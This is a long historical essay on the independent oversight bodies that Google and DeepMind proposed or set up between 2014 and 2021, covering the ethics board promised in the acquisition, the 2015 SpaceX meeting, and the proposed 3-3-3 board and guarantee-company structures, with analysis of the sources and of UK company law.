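# Independent ethics oversight at Google and DeepMind, 2014 to 2021, and why it was abandoned

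## Google, DeepMind and what independent oversight means

Between 2014 and 2021, Google and its London artificial intelligence lab, DeepMind, tried four times to put part of their AI work under outside or independent oversight. Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to turn the lab into a separate legal entity with its own board. From 2016 to 2018, a panel of outside reviewers examined DeepMind's work with British hospitals. In March 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI, which it closed nine days later. Google and DeepMind abandoned all four efforts, and review by Google's own staff took their place.

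### DeepMind and its founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in late 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at human level or above. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, Hal Hodson describes the start-up working in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from University College London (UCL). Building AGI was an unusual ambition at the time, and when Hassabis first presented the company, at a conference in San Francisco in August 2010, he stalled before he could say "AGI".

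Hassabis was a chess prodigy who worked on the video game Theme Park in his teens. He later ran a games studio, Elixir, which he closed in 2005 to take a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL. There he met Legg, a New Zealander with a long-standing interest in AGI. Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's school years, later ran DeepMind's health division. The founders initially raised £2m, including £1.4m from the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested.

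Two beliefs made ownership a serious question for them. They thought AGI might come soon. Legg said in 2011 that he saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME that he would bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found the idea "completely bonkers". The founders also thought AGI would affect almost everything. Hassabis told the Observer, a British newspaper, that he expected it to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems. If both beliefs were right, nobody could be sure that people would be able to control such a system. If they could, its owner would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and a listed company with shareholders to satisfy was not an obvious choice of owner.

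It is hard to establish how far each founder reasoned this way, but their conduct fits it. Hodson reports that Hassabis guarded the lab's independence from the start, and that the founders obtained terms in the 2014 sale meant to keep Google from taking sole control of their technology. Suleyman seems to have pushed hardest, according to a LessWrong post titled *Book review*, which gives one reader's understanding of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis and the fullest history of the lab so far.

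Google bought DeepMind for $600m according to Hodson, or $650m according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In Hodson's account, Hassabis did not need the money because he had plenty of cash and planned to fund research by designing games. Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes him telling Mallaby that he sold because he was "fed up with scrambling around" to justify the project to investors and wanted Google's computers. Both may be true, since enough cash to keep a small lab open does not buy computing on Google's scale. Either way, the founders had tied themselves to Google. They wanted Google's money but distrusted its control, and the efforts that followed were attempts to live with that.

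### Alphabet and the Google executives

In August 2015, nineteen months after the purchase, Google co-founder Larry Page announced a holding company called Alphabet in a letter reprinted in the *2015 Founders' Letter*. Alphabet replaced Google on the stock exchange, and Google became its wholly owned subsidiary. Google kept the internet business, and units far from that business, such as the longevity company Calico, left to become Google's sister companies. Alphabet calls each of these semi-independent companies a "bet", after Page's habit of describing speculative projects as "smaller bets".

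In the letter, Page promised these companies independence within limits. Each would have a strong chief executive to run it, but Page and Brin would decide how much capital it received, make sure it had the right chief executive and set that person's pay. Page repeated the promise in Alphabet's *2016 Founders' Letter*, adding that the new structure had given entrepreneurs the autonomy they needed.

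In his letter, Page did not list DeepMind among the companies leaving Google. Sundar Pichai, the new head of Google, later counted the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, among Google's own advances in AI. But the reorganisation meant that DeepMind's leaders could ask for DeepMind to become a company alongside Google, with its own board. They later proposed a board of three people from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

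DeepMind's leaders would also have had to ask for money. DeepMind lost £282m in 2017, according to Hodson. It spent £200m on staff that year and billed other Alphabet companies £54m. Its leaders did have some informal leverage, because many of the staff felt more loyal to Hassabis and his research programme than to Google, and might otherwise have gone to Facebook or Apple. Successes like AlphaGo also brought publicity that Google valued. This gave DeepMind some protection from its owner, but didn't give anyone outside the two companies a say.

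Four Google executives recur in the history of the four efforts:

- Larry Page was chief executive of Alphabet until December 2019. Hodson calls him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and a sympathiser with DeepMind.
- Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Google in 2015 and took over Alphabet as well when Page stepped down. He still holds both posts.
- David Drummond was Alphabet's chief legal officer, and left in January 2020.
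- Kent Walker, also a lawyer, was Google's general counsel and then its head of global affairs, with responsibility for policy as well as legal matters.

Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google at the end of 2019 and now heads Microsoft's AI division. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai.

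### Six questions about an oversight body

An independent oversight body is a group that examines a company's conduct and includes people the company does not employ. Companies call such groups boards, panels or councils, and the name is a poor guide to what they can do. Six questions are more useful:

1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who pays them, and who pays for their staff and their investigations?
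3. What may they see?
4. May they publish what they find without the company's consent?
5. Can they block a decision, or only advise on it?
6. Who can dissolve the body?

An invented example shows how the answers depend on each other. A water company wants to reopen an old reservoir and asks five outside scientists to check that the water is safe. The managing director picks the scientists, pays each a fee, and can end the panel with an email. The scientists read test summaries from the company and publish an annual report, but they cannot stop the reopening. When they ask for the raw laboratory records, the company refuses. They can complain in the next annual report, by which time the reservoir may be open, or they can resign publicly.

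Suppose a contract lets the local council appoint three of the five scientists and forbids the company to reopen the reservoir without the panel's signature. The panel now has blocking power, the right to stop a decision rather than only advise on it. If the company refuses to hand over the records, the scientists can withhold the signature until they have read them. But if the managing director can still dissolve the panel, he can do so the week before it votes, so the new power gives it little protection. A member who depends on the fee or hopes for a second term also has a reason to be agreeable, even when the panel's written powers are strong.

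A panel with weak formal powers can still embarrass a company into changing course if it may publish freely, and some people prefer that to a vote. Members of DeepMind's health panel disagreed on this point. The panel reviewed work that included Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to deteriorating patients. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. Hodson, citing several people familiar with the event, reports that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, and had asked for members to have the powers of non-executive directors, who vote on a company's board but do not work in its management. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, argued that its governance was "more radical" than Bracken expected, because members owed the company no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Directors usually do owe that duty, so Huppert's defence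 has some force, but it does not answer Bracken's complaint that the panel could not make DeepMind do anything.

### The state of the evidence

The four efforts left very unequal records. The health panel is the best documented because readers can check its claims, and the company's, against documents that neither controlled. The panel published its findings in reports, and it dealt with public hospitals, which are subject to British freedom of information law. Hodson used freedom of information requests to report that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice before announcing that Google would absorb the health unit. The UK's information commissioner had separately found that one partner hospital broke the law in handling patient data.

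Google publicly announced its 2019 council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). The announcement is first-hand evidence of what Google said about the council's purpose and membership, but much weaker evidence of how executives chose the members or what they meant to do with the advice.

The ethics board and the independence talks were private, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists. Hodson spoke to 25 sources, most of them anonymous because they were not authorised to talk. His account of the contract behind the ethics board comes from one person familiar with the transaction, and his statement that all three founders sat on the board comes from another. Hassabis declined repeated interview requests, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. It said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days"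 and, in the reply he prints, did not deny that the contract existed. This makes the outline of his account fairly credible. The contract source's opinion that the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing deserves more caution, since people close to a deal have reasons to think well of it.

Mallaby had much better access. He talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also interviewed Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and outsiders such as the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He could name the sources of recollections that Hodson had only anonymously, if at all. But the access also brought him close to his subject. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Hassabis appeared on stage together in London as the book came out. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", a line that Mallaby's employer, the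 Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

Several reviewers noticed the book's warmth towards Hassabis. UnHerd's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) suggests that he had grown used to telling certain stories about himself, such as the lost chess game at eleven that supposedly turned him towards science, and was fashioning a persona even in his modesty. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* remarks on how little controversy the book contains. Devangshu Datta's *The deep mind of Demis Hassabis* (2026) says that Mallaby struggled to stay neutral on the ethics of AI but was sympathetic to Suleyman, and the LessWrong reviewer came away with a higher opinion of Suleyman. So the book does not simply take Hassabis's side against his former partner.

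The more likely problem is a bias towards DeepMind over Google. Hassabis and Suleyman fell out, but they had been on the same side in the talks, and both have an interest in being remembered as the people who fought for oversight. The Council's description of the book does not name Page, Pichai, Drummond or Walker among the book's sources, though Mallaby may well have spoken to some of them. Still, statements about why Google refused something are best treated as largely the testimony of the people it refused.

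According to Datta, Mallaby's conversations spanned three years, so most of them took place after 2022, by which time the talks were over and OpenAI's ChatGPT had changed the industry. Hassabis was by then a senior Google executive with a reason to be tactful about his employer, and he was recalling negotiations up to a decade old.

Some parts of these accounts are therefore more reliable than others. Where Hodson and Mallaby agree that a document existed or that a proposal had certain terms, they are probably right, though they may have relied on some of the same insiders. Claims about motives and private conversations are less reliable, particularly when only one participant describes them. Hassabis is more believable when he admits that a plan of his failed than when he says he expected it to fail.

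## The ethics board promised in the 2014 sale

### Two bidders and two conditions

Hassabis always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on conversations with more than 80 people, traces his change of mind to the rising price of researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto published work on a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy, then put themselves up for auction. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out. The three stopped the auction at $44m because they wanted to work for Google. DeepMind could not count on keeping its own scientists when it couldn't match such bids, and Hassabis decided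 he had to sell.

By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind. The founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Google bought DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Google offered $650m, while Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to their conditions.

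It seems fairly certain that Facebook offered more money. Fortune (2026) also reports that Hassabis turned down a higher bid from Zuckerberg. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told The Guardian in January 2017 (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*) that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He believed the founders chose Google partly because of the board, but said he had not been privy to the negotiations.

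It is less clear how much the board mattered in the founders' decision. *Book review* summarises Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and chose Google mainly for its computers. But the founders fought when the board stalled, which suggests they cared about more than the computers. Google offered both the computers and the board, so they never had to choose between them.

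Elon Musk was a third would-be buyer. He had invested $5m in DeepMind after a 2012 lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, where Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines might threaten even a colony on Mars. Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk invested to keep an eye on the lab. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy it, he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop the deal. They spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and nineteen months later Musk attended a meeting about DeepMind's ethics.

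Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind range from $400m to $650m. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put it at more than $500m, and Fortune (2023) put it at $500m. The Guardian reported £400m, about $660m at the exchange rate then, so part of the spread may come from confusing pounds with dollars.

The military ban was simpler than the ethics board, but its scope is also uncertain. Metz and colleagues describe a ban on military purposes, and TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Other accounts include surveillance, which would make the promise much wider, since police forces and intelligence agencies buy surveillance tools as well as armies do. Someone would have to interpret any version of the promise. For example, Google might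 build a DeepMind method for recognising objects in pictures into an image service that any customer can rent, and a defence ministry might then use the service to sort drone footage. An ethics board would have been the natural body to decide whether this broke the promise, but no published document gave it that job. The promise held for some years before Google abandoned it.

### What the contract is said to contain

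For five years, outsiders knew only that Google had agreed to some kind of board. Then, in 2019, Hodson reported a much stronger promise. According to his source, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, and senior barristers in London drafted it. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. If the source is right, the board had more than blocking power, and Google bought the company without the final say over the most valuable thing it might ever make.

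The board's power, however, would begin only once DeepMind built AGI. Hodson does not report how the contract defines AGI, or who decides whether DeepMind has built it. If the lab produced a program that could do most office work but was hopeless at physics, Google could call it a useful product and start selling it, while the founders could call it AGI and claim it for the board. Unless the contract contains a good test, lawyers would have to settle the dispute. Before AGI, as far as anyone has reported, the board would have no contractual say over what DeepMind was making, such as game-playing programs and software to cool Google's data centres.

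The contract would also have been hard to enforce. After the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, so DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent. A parent can normally replace the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary, and new directors could drop the case. The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had also signed in their own names, but Hodson says only that both parties signed. Their strongest leverage was probably the threat to leave and take the staff with them, which did not depend on a contract.

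Hodson's other source put all three founders on the board. If so, the Ethics Board protected DeepMind from Google but did much less to protect the public from the lab. Hodson's first source seems to have valued the board because it protected DeepMind. Tallinn, by contrast, spoke of a "neutral" board that would oversee DeepMind's operations, and according to Metz and colleagues, the founders' condition was an independent board. Founders who run the lab can hardly be neutral about it. Other members may have balanced them, but Hodson could not name any.

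This account never became official. Hodson cites no statement from Google confirming that the contract existed or describing its terms. The companies' representatives said much less in public.

### Three years of questions

The acquisition announcement had not mentioned an ethics board, and the public learned of it from a leak. On 26 January 2014 Efrati reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Google had agreed to set up the board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology, citing two people familiar with the deal. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* noted that outsiders did not know how Google would structure the board, who would sit on it or when it would be consulted. The magazine added that DeepMind did not look especially sinister at the time, since companies had mostly used its software in e-commerce and games.

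The first extended criticism came within days, from two professional ethicists, Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) began with the rumours that the silence had encouraged. One was that Google was building a robot army, since it had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the American military. Another was that it only wanted better search results. Lin and Selinger asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity.

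They were not hostile to the founders, and argued that AI's developers were right to feel under pressure because AI already helped to run aircraft, stock markets and surveillance programs. They compared DeepMind to someone who wants to be sure that a customer knows how to own a gun responsibly before selling him one. The comparison is apt, but it also shows why the founders' position was weak. A gun seller can refuse the sale, but once the customer has the gun, the seller has to rely on the law or the customer's good faith. Before they signed, the founders could have gone to Facebook or stayed independent for a while. Afterwards, they depended on Google to keep a promise whose terms were not public.

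Their own public statements over the next three years were vague, and the tense kept changing. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported on a magazine profile of Hassabis that described the board as still being set up. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2015, Suleyman complained that talk of AI risk had overshadowed everything else. He said AI was a tool that people would control, like a washing machine or a tractor. When someone in the audience asked about the ethics board, DeepMind again refused to name the members, according to Business Insider's *Google*. Suleyman did say that year that he wanted to publish the names.

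The Guardian's reporters asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times and got one answer on the record, from Hassabis at a press conference about AlphaGo in January 2016. He said that DeepMind had convened its ethics board and that it was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters. Its purpose at that stage was to educate its members about the issues, he said, and nothing had happened worth announcing. Some months later a profile of Hassabis, excerpted on the blog pbokelly (2016), described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis expected to release their names "shortly" and was also trying to set up a similar external board, which several computing companies would share.

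DeepMind helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016 with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and Suleyman became one of its two interim co-chairs. The partnership may be what Hassabis meant by a shared board, or what was left of that idea. Suleyman said at the time that it would complement the internal board, not replace it.

Google never published the names of the board's members, and at a technology conference in December 2016 Suleyman no longer promised to. According to Nature World News, he said that the board would concentrate on general-purpose learning systems, that the risks it was first meant to address were decades away, and that it was only one part of a larger apparatus. Google was building a team of academics, policy researchers, economists and lawyers to work on such questions, but it had only three or four people. When someone asked what gave Google the right to choose the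 board's members without oversight, Suleyman replied that he had said exactly the same thing to Larry Page. A founder of the lab had thus taken this objection to the top of the company, and a year later it had produced no visible result.

When The Guardian asked again in January 2017, a DeepMind spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI who had experience with ethical questions in other sciences, and that they needed time to learn the state of the field. DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

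Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defended the slow pace. He said the board was supposed to deal with long-term problems, so it was probably more important to do it well than quickly. He also could not think of another small group that had joined a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions ethically. Both points are reasonable, and the second shows how unusual the promise was. But they justify the slow pace much better than the secrecy, because DeepMind could have taken care over new members while naming those it had already chosen. Lucid.AI, a start-up in Texas, had published the names of its six-person ethics board, and DeepMind itself had named the members of its health panel in 2016.

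### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's refusal to say whether the board had met looks odder now, because a meeting had taken place seventeen months before the Guardian article. Three people familiar with the meeting told Metz and colleagues that DeepMind's ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson describes what must be the same gathering, but calls the body a "safety council" that Page had agreed to create with Musk as a member. He says those who came included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

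Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house, but they had fallen out badly over AI. According to Metz and colleagues, they argued about it in front of other guests at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw.

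Isaacson sets this quarrel at a party in 2013. The two may have argued twice, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject almost obsessively, but both accounts include the insult, so they probably describe one event. The date affects how we understand the meeting. If the quarrel was in 2013, Page agreed to have Musk on the council knowing what he thought, which was rather generous. If it was in July 2015, the two men had to meet about a month after a public row that nearly ended their friendship. Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the guests and tie the party to Musk's 44th birthday, which fell in 2015, so their date is more reliable.

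Beyond the bad temper, Musk and Page disagreed about whether it would be a disaster for machines to surpass humans. A safety board can function when its members disagree about how likely a disaster is, because they can look for evidence. But Page, according to Isaacson, thought such machines would simply be the next stage of evolution. When the technology's owner holds that view and another member thinks it means extinction, the board has no common standard for judging a research plan.

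Little is known about what happened at the meeting. The participants heard DeepMind's plans, but no one who has described the meeting mentions a vote, a written mandate or a date for the next session. Isaacson writes that the council never met again and that Musk dismissed it in a single obscene word. Musk had his own reasons for wanting the council to fail or succeed, so his verdict deserves some caution, but the absence of any reported result supports it.

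### OpenAI

By the end of 2015 Musk had founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, to counter Google. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited both men to SpaceX in good faith, and that they used what they heard there "to double-cross him".

It is hard to tell whether they learned anything they needed at the SpaceX meeting. Musk had invested in DeepMind to watch it and had tried to buy it, so he presumably knew its general direction. The complaint of bad faith depends more on what he intended when he went into the meeting. Metz and colleagues write that OpenAI came out of a dinner Musk had with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the July party. That dinner was therefore within weeks of the SpaceX meeting, before or after. If the dinner came first, Musk was thinking about a competitor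 while he listened to DeepMind's plans.

Isaacson puts the meeting first. He writes that it disappointed Musk, who then began a series of dinners on how to counter Google, met President Obama in May 2015 to suggest regulation, and finally turned to Altman. This order cannot be right if the meeting took place in August, three months after Musk met Obama. In any case, Musk distrusted Google before the board existed. According to Fortune (2026), the acquisition itself scared him into starting a rival. The meeting may have confirmed his opinion, but it seems unlikely to have led to OpenAI's founding by itself, and a better-run board would probably not have prevented it.

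The founding of OpenAI seriously undermined the idea behind the board. Hassabis had hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers into one team, a little like the Manhattan Project. A single team would need trustworthy oversight, and it made sense to invite the people who worried most. But according to Isaacson, Musk and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems under large corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many systems would check each other. Musk recalled in Fortune (2023) that he later told Page a "countervailing force" would not have been necessary if Page had been less cavalier about safety. They were arguing because Page felt betrayed after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google with a salary of $1.9m.

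The two remedies are difficult to combine. Someone who is building a competing lab can't sit on a board that hears confidential research plans. Once DeepMind had rivals, it needed overseers who knew enough to judge its work but had no stake in another lab's, and such people were scarce. This may partly explain why the spokesperson in 2017 preferred experts from outside AI, who needed years to catch up.

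### One board or several

The sources do not make clear whether the SpaceX gathering was the board that Google had promised in the sale. They describe bodies with different names, members and tasks.

| Account | Name | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues, on August 2015 | Ethics board | Musk among those present | Make sure the technology did no harm after the sale |
| Isaacson, on the same meeting | Safety council | Musk, Page, Hassabis, Schmidt, Hoffman and a few others | Not described |
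| Hassabis in The Guardian, January 2016 | Ethics board, "internal" | Not named | For the time being, to educate its members |
| Profile in pbokelly, 2016 | Internal ethics board | Philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople | Not described |
| Hodson, 2019 | Ethics Board | DeepMind's three founders, others unknown | Control AGI technology once it exists |

The evidence for a single board is fairly good. Metz and colleagues relied on three people who knew about the meeting, and they write that the founders had insisted on this board as part of the sale. Hassabis's statement five months later that DeepMind had "convened" its board also fits an August meeting. On this reading, DeepMind held one session, lost Musk and Hoffman to a competitor, and kept describing the board as active while it looked for new members. The "progressing very well" of January 2016 then sounds generous, since both men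 had attended the meeting and had left by that time.

Hodson's panel is harder to reconcile with the SpaceX group. A contract that barristers drafted to govern AGI probably would not have given a seat to Musk, who had just tried to buy DeepMind, and Isaacson's phrase for the group suggests a looser arrangement that Page had agreed to. Musk, two Google executives and the co-founder of LinkedIn also don't match the description of philosophers and lawyers, though the few others present might. There may therefore have been two bodies from the start, a contractual panel that would become active only when AGI arrived and an advisory group that was supposed to discuss safety in the meantime. Or the contractual panel may have existed only on paper, with each public description referring to whichever version DeepMind was trying to assemble at the time.

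Most likely, the SpaceX meeting was a real attempt to start the promised board, the attempt collapsed, and DeepMind then looked for lower-profile specialists to serve on it. It is unknown whether those specialists ever met as a group. If the contract exists as Hodson's source described it, these events may not have affected it, because it was written for AGI, which did not yet exist.

### The board against the six questions

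Google apparently had the decisive say over who joined. In Isaacson's account, Page agreed to create the council, and in 2016 Suleyman accepted the premise that Google chose the members. Nobody seems to have screened them for conflicts of interest. Of the five people on record as attending the SpaceX meeting, Page and Schmidt ran the company that owned the technology, Hassabis ran the lab, Musk had lost a bid for it, and Hoffman soon backed its competitor. None was an ethicist, and each had something to gain or lose from what DeepMind did next, so from the start the board failed to meet the founders' condition that it be independent.

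There is no information about pay or staff. The members heard what DeepMind chose to present, and no source mentions a right to inspect documents, interview researchers or commission work of their own. Hassabis described the proceedings as confidential, so members could not publish. The scientists on the water company's panel could at least resign in public, but the ethics board's membership was secret, so a resignation would have gone unnoticed. Musk's departure became public only years later, through reporters and his biographer.

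Whether the board had the power to block anything depends on whether Hodson's source is right. The contract may have given the board complete control over AGI, but nobody has reported that it gave the board control over anything else. DeepMind and Google published no mandate, so outsiders could not tell which products or research projects the board was responsible for, or blame it for failing to act. Suleyman said the risks were decades away, which would have made even the power over AGI seem remote, although Legg had thought that AGI might come much sooner.

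No one announced the end of the ethics board, and it is difficult to say who ended it. If Isaacson is right that it met only once, then somebody at Google or DeepMind stopped calling meetings, which required no vote or explanation. Members had no known right to convene themselves. DeepMind's founders still wanted independent oversight. Their next proposal, the 3-3-3 board, would have put independent members on the governing board of a separate company, where directors have legal duties and votes.

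## The structures DeepMind proposed to Google, 2015 to 2018

The ethics board had left DeepMind's founders relying on a contract that would matter only once AGI arrived, so from 2015 they asked Google to change who owned and governed the lab. Mallaby's biography is the main source for these talks. In his account, DeepMind first hoped to become an Alphabet bet with independent directors, and then a nonprofit-style company that nobody would own. Pichai suggested splitting research from commercial work, and by 2018 the two sides had a term sheet that included ten years of funding.

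The nonprofit-style company is the best documented of these proposals, because the journalist Parmy Olson reported it in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, well before Mallaby's book. DeepMind's statement at the time, quoted in The Verge Today, acknowledged only that it had explored different structures within the Alphabet group. That description would fit the proposed Alphabet bet, but hardly the founders' plan to leave.

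### A bet with nine directors

Calico and Alphabet's other bets were the obvious model. DeepMind would leave Google and become its sister company, with a board of three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. This would have given independents much more power than the ethics board did. Directors normally approve a company's budget, strategy and senior appointments, so the independents could have voted on DeepMind's current work without waiting for AGI.

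If a simple majority decides, a motion needs five votes, so each side has to win over two of the three independents. For example, if Alphabet wanted to sell a DeepMind vision system to a police force and the DeepMind directors objected, the vote would be split three to three and the independents would decide. The arrangement also restrains DeepMind, whose founders could not launch something risky if Alphabet and two of the independents objected.

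A single compliant appointment could upset this balance, though. Suppose each of the three independents decides separately and has a 60% chance of siding with DeepMind. DeepMind then has about a 65% chance of getting the two votes it needs (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648). If one of the three always votes with Alphabet, DeepMind needs both of the others, and its chance falls by almost half, to 36%.

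If one independent member missed the meeting and the other two disagreed, the vote would be four against four. The default rules for British companies, in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, give the chair a casting vote, so the side that supplied the chair would win. Without a casting vote the motion would fail, which would stop the sale if the motion was to approve the police contract but let it go ahead if the motion was to forbid it. The board would therefore have had real power to block only those decisions that Alphabet had to bring to it first.

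It is not clear who would have appointed the independents, which may matter more than the number of seats. If Alphabet had chosen them, it could have filled six of the nine seats with people it liked. If both sides had needed to approve every candidate, either could have kept a seat empty by rejecting everyone. With only two independents left, each side would have needed both of them to pass anything, so the vacancy would have helped whichever side wanted no change. The independents could also have chosen their own successors, which would have protected them from both companies but made a bad member hard to replace.

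DeepMind was a private company limited by shares, as its *Annual Return* (2012) records, and after the sale it had one shareholder. If DeepMind had kept that form as an Alphabet bet, Alphabet would have controlled every share and could have removed directors on its own. Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a company remove a director early by ordinary resolution, "notwithstanding anything in any agreement between it and him". RWK Goodman's *A company's statutory right to remove a director* (2018) explains that an ordinary resolution needs more than 50% of the votes.

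Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a shareholder who wants to remove a director must give 28 days' special notice and hold a general meeting, and cannot use a written resolution, according to LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK*. The Act's explanatory note says that the meeting protects the director's right to be heard. An independent director of DeepMind could therefore have spoken at the meeting, but Alphabet's representative could still have voted to remove him.

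Alphabet might not have needed to go that far. Under the default rules, shareholders can order directors to act or not to act by a special resolution, which takes 75% of the votes. Directors also have a legal duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and Alphabet would have been the only member. DeepMind's directors still report on that duty every year. In *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, published for the 2024 financial year, they say they intended to promote the company's long-term success and considered its stakeholders. An independent director who thought a profitable product was dangerous could have raised its effect on the public, but would still have had a duty to promote the company's success for Alphabet's benefit.

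A company's constitution can limit a shareholder's power to remove directors. In Bushell v Faith, a 1970 case, a brother and two sisters each held 100 shares in a family company whose constitution tripled a director's votes when the others tried to remove him. The brother's 300 votes defeated the sisters' 200, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed it. DeepMind could have asked for a few shares with similar voting rights for its independent directors. Those shares would also have needed extra votes on changes to the constitution, because otherwise Alphabet could have deleted the clause. But Alphabet would have had to agree to this in advance, and it had little reason to.

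A 3-3-3 board with the power to hire and fire Hassabis would have had more authority than Page had offered any other bet. Even with secure seats, though, its directors could not have set their own budget, because Page had kept that decision, and the choice of each bet's chief executive, for himself and Brin.

### A company without shares

The founders next proposed making DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British form common among nonprofits. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Nobody can buy a controlling stake because there are no shares.

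Olson's reporting supports this part of Mallaby's account. According to the summary in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), her article listed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among the options DeepMind's leaders proposed. The founders argued that a single corporate entity should not control such powerful AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). This argument went further than the reasoning behind the 3-3-3 board, which would have left DeepMind under Alphabet's ownership.

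DeepMind called the new body a global interest company, which is not a legal category. Olson calls it a "global interest corporation" and compares it to an NGO or a UN body. In an interview about her book (Hendrix, 2024, *The Race for AI Supremacy*), she said that an ethics board would have governed the company, that DeepMind had approached people like Barack Obama and Al Gore and others connected with the UN and universities, and that some had agreed to join. The founders had evidently moved a long way from the SpaceX meeting, where most of those present had a commercial interest in AI. But eminent people are not necessarily independent or well informed. Gore had advised Google in its early years and sat on Apple's board, and former politicians would have relied heavily on DeepMind's staff to explain the research.

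A charter would have set out DeepMind's purposes. A statement of public-spirited purposes has little legal effect in a company that exists to make money for its shareholders. But if a company's purposes go beyond benefiting its members, the *Companies Act 2006* requires its directors to pursue those purposes. If the charter had committed DeepMind to developing AGI for the public good, directors who refused Google a dangerous use of the technology would have been doing their legal duty. How much this helps depends on the wording, because a duty to benefit humanity is so broad that directors could defend almost any decision under it, including one to sell.

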